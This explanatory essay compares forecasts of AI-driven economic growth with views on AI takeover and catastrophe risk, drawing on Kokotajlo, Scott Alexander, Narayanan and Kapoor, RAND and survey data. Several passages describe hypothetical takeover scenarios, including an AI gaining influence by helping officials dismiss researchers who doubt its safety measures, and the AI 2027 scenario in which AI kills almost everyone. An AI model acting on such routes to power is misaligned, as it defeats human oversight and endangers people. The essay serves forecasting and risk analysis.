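Both teams accept that AI will be a normal technology until the arrival of "strong AGI", meaning AI that can do virtually everything people can, just as well but faster and cheaper. They also agree that if companies developed and deployed strong AGI within the next decade, the results would not be normal at all. In the joint statement, Kokotajlo gave a median date of 2030 for strong AGI, and his co-authors Thomas Larsen and Eli Lifland gave 2033 and 2035. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to outperform the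 best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years.

These two teams therefore disagree mainly about AI itself. Economists and AI insiders also disagree about what very capable AI would do to the economy. In Karger and colleagues' survey, economists expected growth of only 3.3% even if AI surpassed humans at most tasks by 2030. That scenario falls short of strong AGI, so the comparison is inexact, but the result suggests that many economists would expect fairly ordinary growth even in a world that Narayanan and Kapoor would not consider normal.

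One of the teams' shared predictions already looks too cautious. They expected AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029, but in 2026 AI solved several famous math problems.

### People who combine the views differently

Narayanan and Kapoor say their economic and safety arguments barely overlap, so a reader can accept one without the other. The economic argument is that better AI will not overcome the obstacles to adoption, and the safety argument is that people can control AI even when it is misaligned.

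Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, accepts much of the economic argument but still takes the danger seriously. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, he gives a 50% chance that AI will be able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs by 2034. By his median estimates, AI will take another ten years after reaching that point to do half of those jobs, but only four to become smarter than the top human geniuses in most fields. Superhuman AI would therefore probably arrive while businesses were still adopting human-level AI. In his most likely scenario, GDP "goes vertical" in the late 2030s and early 2040s, and people lose the ability to stop AI at about the same time.

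Alexander does not think catastrophe is the most likely outcome. He gives a 20% chance that the first AI systems people can no longer stop will want to eliminate humanity. If that doesn't happen, he sees a 30% chance that humanity's future is permanently diminished in some other way, such as by a brutal government using AI to rule. The chance of avoiding both is

0.8 × 0.7 = 56%

so one of the authors of the best-known takeover scenario considers very fast growth without a catastrophe somewhat more likely than not.

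Dario Amodei, who has suggested growth of 10 to 15% a year, also worries about catastrophe. In 2023 he signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, according to Moneywise's *Viral Dallas Fed chart shows 3 possible AI futures*.

Charles Jones expects growth to rise slowly but also worries about catastrophe. In an October 2025 talk summarized in the Hoover Institution's *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2025), he asked whether society is "massively underinvesting" in reducing AI's dangers, including existential risk. Even a small chance of extinction could justify a lot of spending, so his question doesn't imply that he expects a takeover.

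Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett are harder to place. In their 2025 debate, Barnett's median estimate of the time until growth stayed above 5% for a couple of years was 10 to 15 years, and Erdil's was about 35. Barnett was 70 to 80% sure that cheap AI as good as people at everything would push growth above 30%. Both thought most of AI's economic value would come from doing huge amounts of ordinary work, and only a small part from brilliant scientific discoveries.

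They also discussed moving beyond stories about a single AGI and "utopia vs. doom" to consider a world of many AI systems shaped by economic forces. That world could have fast growth without a sudden takeover. Describing it doesn't amount to predicting that people will stay in control, because they could lose control gradually as they handed more decisions to many separate systems.

The table places only people whose published statements or signatures support both parts of their position.

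| | Takes the risk of an AI catastrophe seriously | Expects people to keep control |
|---|---|---|
| **Very fast growth expected or thought possible** | Daniel Kokotajlo, Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland, Scott Alexander, Dario Amodei | No one placed |
| **Gradual growth expected** | Charles Jones | Arvind Narayanan, Sayash Kapoor |

The concerns in the left column range from Kokotajlo's detailed takeover scenario to Jones's question about spending. Although the cell for fast growth under human control is empty, Erdil and Barnett may well belong there. Jones's position is the clearest exception to the idea that the two disputes are the same.

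### Losing control before growth speeds up

Slow economic growth might not mean that people still control AI. In 2020, Kokotajlo argued in *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds* that the "point of no return", when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI, could come years before GDP accelerates.

To speed up the world economy, AI has to be cheap enough to replace many workers, and companies have to design and test products, build factories and compete with established firms. An AI system might need to do much less to gain power. If officials were already inclined to believe that the system's safety measures worked, it might only have to help them dismiss the researchers who disagreed.

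Kokotajlo imagines a human-level AI system that costs $10,000 for each hour of thought. At 2,000 hours a year, it would cost $20 million to do one full-time job, so no firm would use it as an accountant. A government might still pay for its advice on strategy. The system could then become influential while GDP hardly changed.

Kokotajlo also points to European colonialism. By 1700, European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, but world economic growth did not pick up much until about 1850. The example shows that a technological lead can bring lasting power without an economic boom. But European expansion took centuries, and the conquerors already had armies and governments behind them, so it does not show that AI could gain power quickly. He warns against relying heavily on such comparisons.

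One objection is that AI has many more ways to be useful than to take power, so some increase in growth should come first. Kokotajlo answers that faster growth might require AI to automate about 30% of human tasks, and that AI that can do this might also have the skills for at least one route to a takeover. The 30% figure is a guess, and skills alone don't give a system access to anything important. Kokotajlo accepts that the stock market value of leading AI companies would be a better early sign than GDP.

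Kokotajlo thinks people could lose control of AI before growth accelerates, but also as it accelerates or years afterwards. In *AI 2027*, written five years later, people lose control just as GDP is taking off. His argument is strongest as a warning against taking ordinary GDP figures as a sign of safety.

### Fast growth under human control

The AI Futures Project has itself proposed a future with explosive growth and no takeover. Its July 2026 plan would delay superintelligence until 2040 by slowing research, making AI companies more open and spreading power across more companies and countries, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Rodriguez and Cox describe economic growth in the plan as "roughly doubling every year". This could mean that the economy doubles each year, which is 100% growth, or that the growth rate doubles, which would take it from 2% to 32% in four years. So people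 who want to slow AI down because they fear a takeover can still expect explosive growth.

Most growth models assume that people stay in control and own the machines, that markets set prices, and that nobody seizes anyone else's property. The research organization RAND states its assumption explicitly in a model that compares a "Tool World", where AI only assists people, with an "Agent World", where AI can replace workers completely. Annual growth is higher in the Agent World by an average of 3.8 percentage points and a median of 2.6. RAND calls its results an upper bound on the gains because the Agent World assumes that advanced AI is safe and aligned, which nobody has yet shown to be achievable.

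In early 2026, some writers on AI safety objected that economists often leave such assumptions unstated, even though AI powerful enough to transform the economy could also overturn laws, markets and democratic government. A defender of the models can answer that one sentence is enough, such as "this forecast assumes that AI is aligned and that today's institutions survive," and that economists do not have to list every way their assumptions might fail.

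A short disclaimer works better for a forecast of total output than for a forecast of who will benefit. Suppose a rich donor sets up a foundation to advance science and puts AI in charge. The foundation owns its discoveries and reinvests everything it earns. The AI does what the donor asked and the courts protect the foundation's property, but the income never reaches other people, and nobody can redirect it. If many organizations worked this way, GDP could grow very quickly while most people gained little. Aligned AI and secure property rights would not be enough to prevent this, so anyone forecasting wages or inequality also has to specify whom the AI serves.

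A takeover might not reduce total output. In *AI 2027*, the economy grows faster after people lose control, because the AI builds more factories and robots. A forecast of explosive growth could therefore prove correct in a world the forecaster would consider a disaster.

### Disaster without fast growth

AI could also cause a disaster even if the economy grows slowly. An AI system that helped terrorists make a new disease could kill millions of people without making any business more productive. Kokotajlo argues that dozens of actors can already cause an existential catastrophe, while none can accelerate world economic growth. The figure of dozens is his judgement, but nuclear weapons show that destructive power does not require fast growth.

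A simple calculation shows why an economist who expects gradual growth might still want to spend heavily on safety. Suppose society values preventing one death at $10 million, roughly the figure American regulators use. A 1% chance of extinction then has a cost of

1% × $10 million = $100,000 per person

which is more than US GDP per person for a year. Cutting the chance from 1% to 0.9% would be worth $10,000 per person, or about $3.4 trillion for the US population. This calculation doesn't include a growth forecast. The result depends on the size of the risk and on whether spending would actually reduce it, and both are very uncertain.

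A chart from the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas puts growth and extinction side by side. Mark Wynne and Lillian Derr published it in June 2025 to illustrate four possible paths for US GDP per person up to 2050. Moneywise describes them:

- Growth continues at its long-run rate of about 1.9% a year.
- AI adds 0.3 percentage points a year for a decade, making the average American about $2,900 a year richer by 2050.
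- Income shoots upwards as AI brings almost unlimited abundance.
- Income falls to zero, on a line labelled "extinction".

Wynne and Derr see little empirical evidence for either extreme, so the chart does not show that the bank expects either. The chart also presents abundance and extinction as alternatives, although in *AI 2027* extinction follows abundance. Income per person in that scenario would soar for more than two years before the AI killed almost everyone. The robot economy would then keep growing, but hardly any people would be left to count when calculating income per person.

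### Whether surveys show a link

The best test of the overlap would be a survey that asked the same people about both economic growth and AI catastrophe, then reported how closely the two sets of answers were related. No published survey appears to have done this.

In a large survey of AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues, the median respondent put the chance of an extremely bad long-run outcome, such as human extinction, at 5%. According to Moneywise, 38% put it at 10% or more. Respondents also estimated when AI will outperform people at all tasks, but that is not a forecast of GDP.

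Participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament forecast both existential risk and explosive growth. The published medians are for groups, so they don't show whether the people who expected the fastest growth were also the most worried about existential risk. If AI experts gave higher answers than superforecasters to both questions, the answers could look closely related overall even if they were unrelated within each group. Researchers could check this with the participants' individual answers.

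The best available evidence comes from the institute's smaller 2023 project, in which sceptics and worried participants were about equally confident that very capable AI would arrive by 2100 but remained far apart on the risk of catastrophe. People can therefore expect very capable AI without fearing a takeover. But the project was small, and it did not test whether the people who feared a catastrophe also expected explosive growth.
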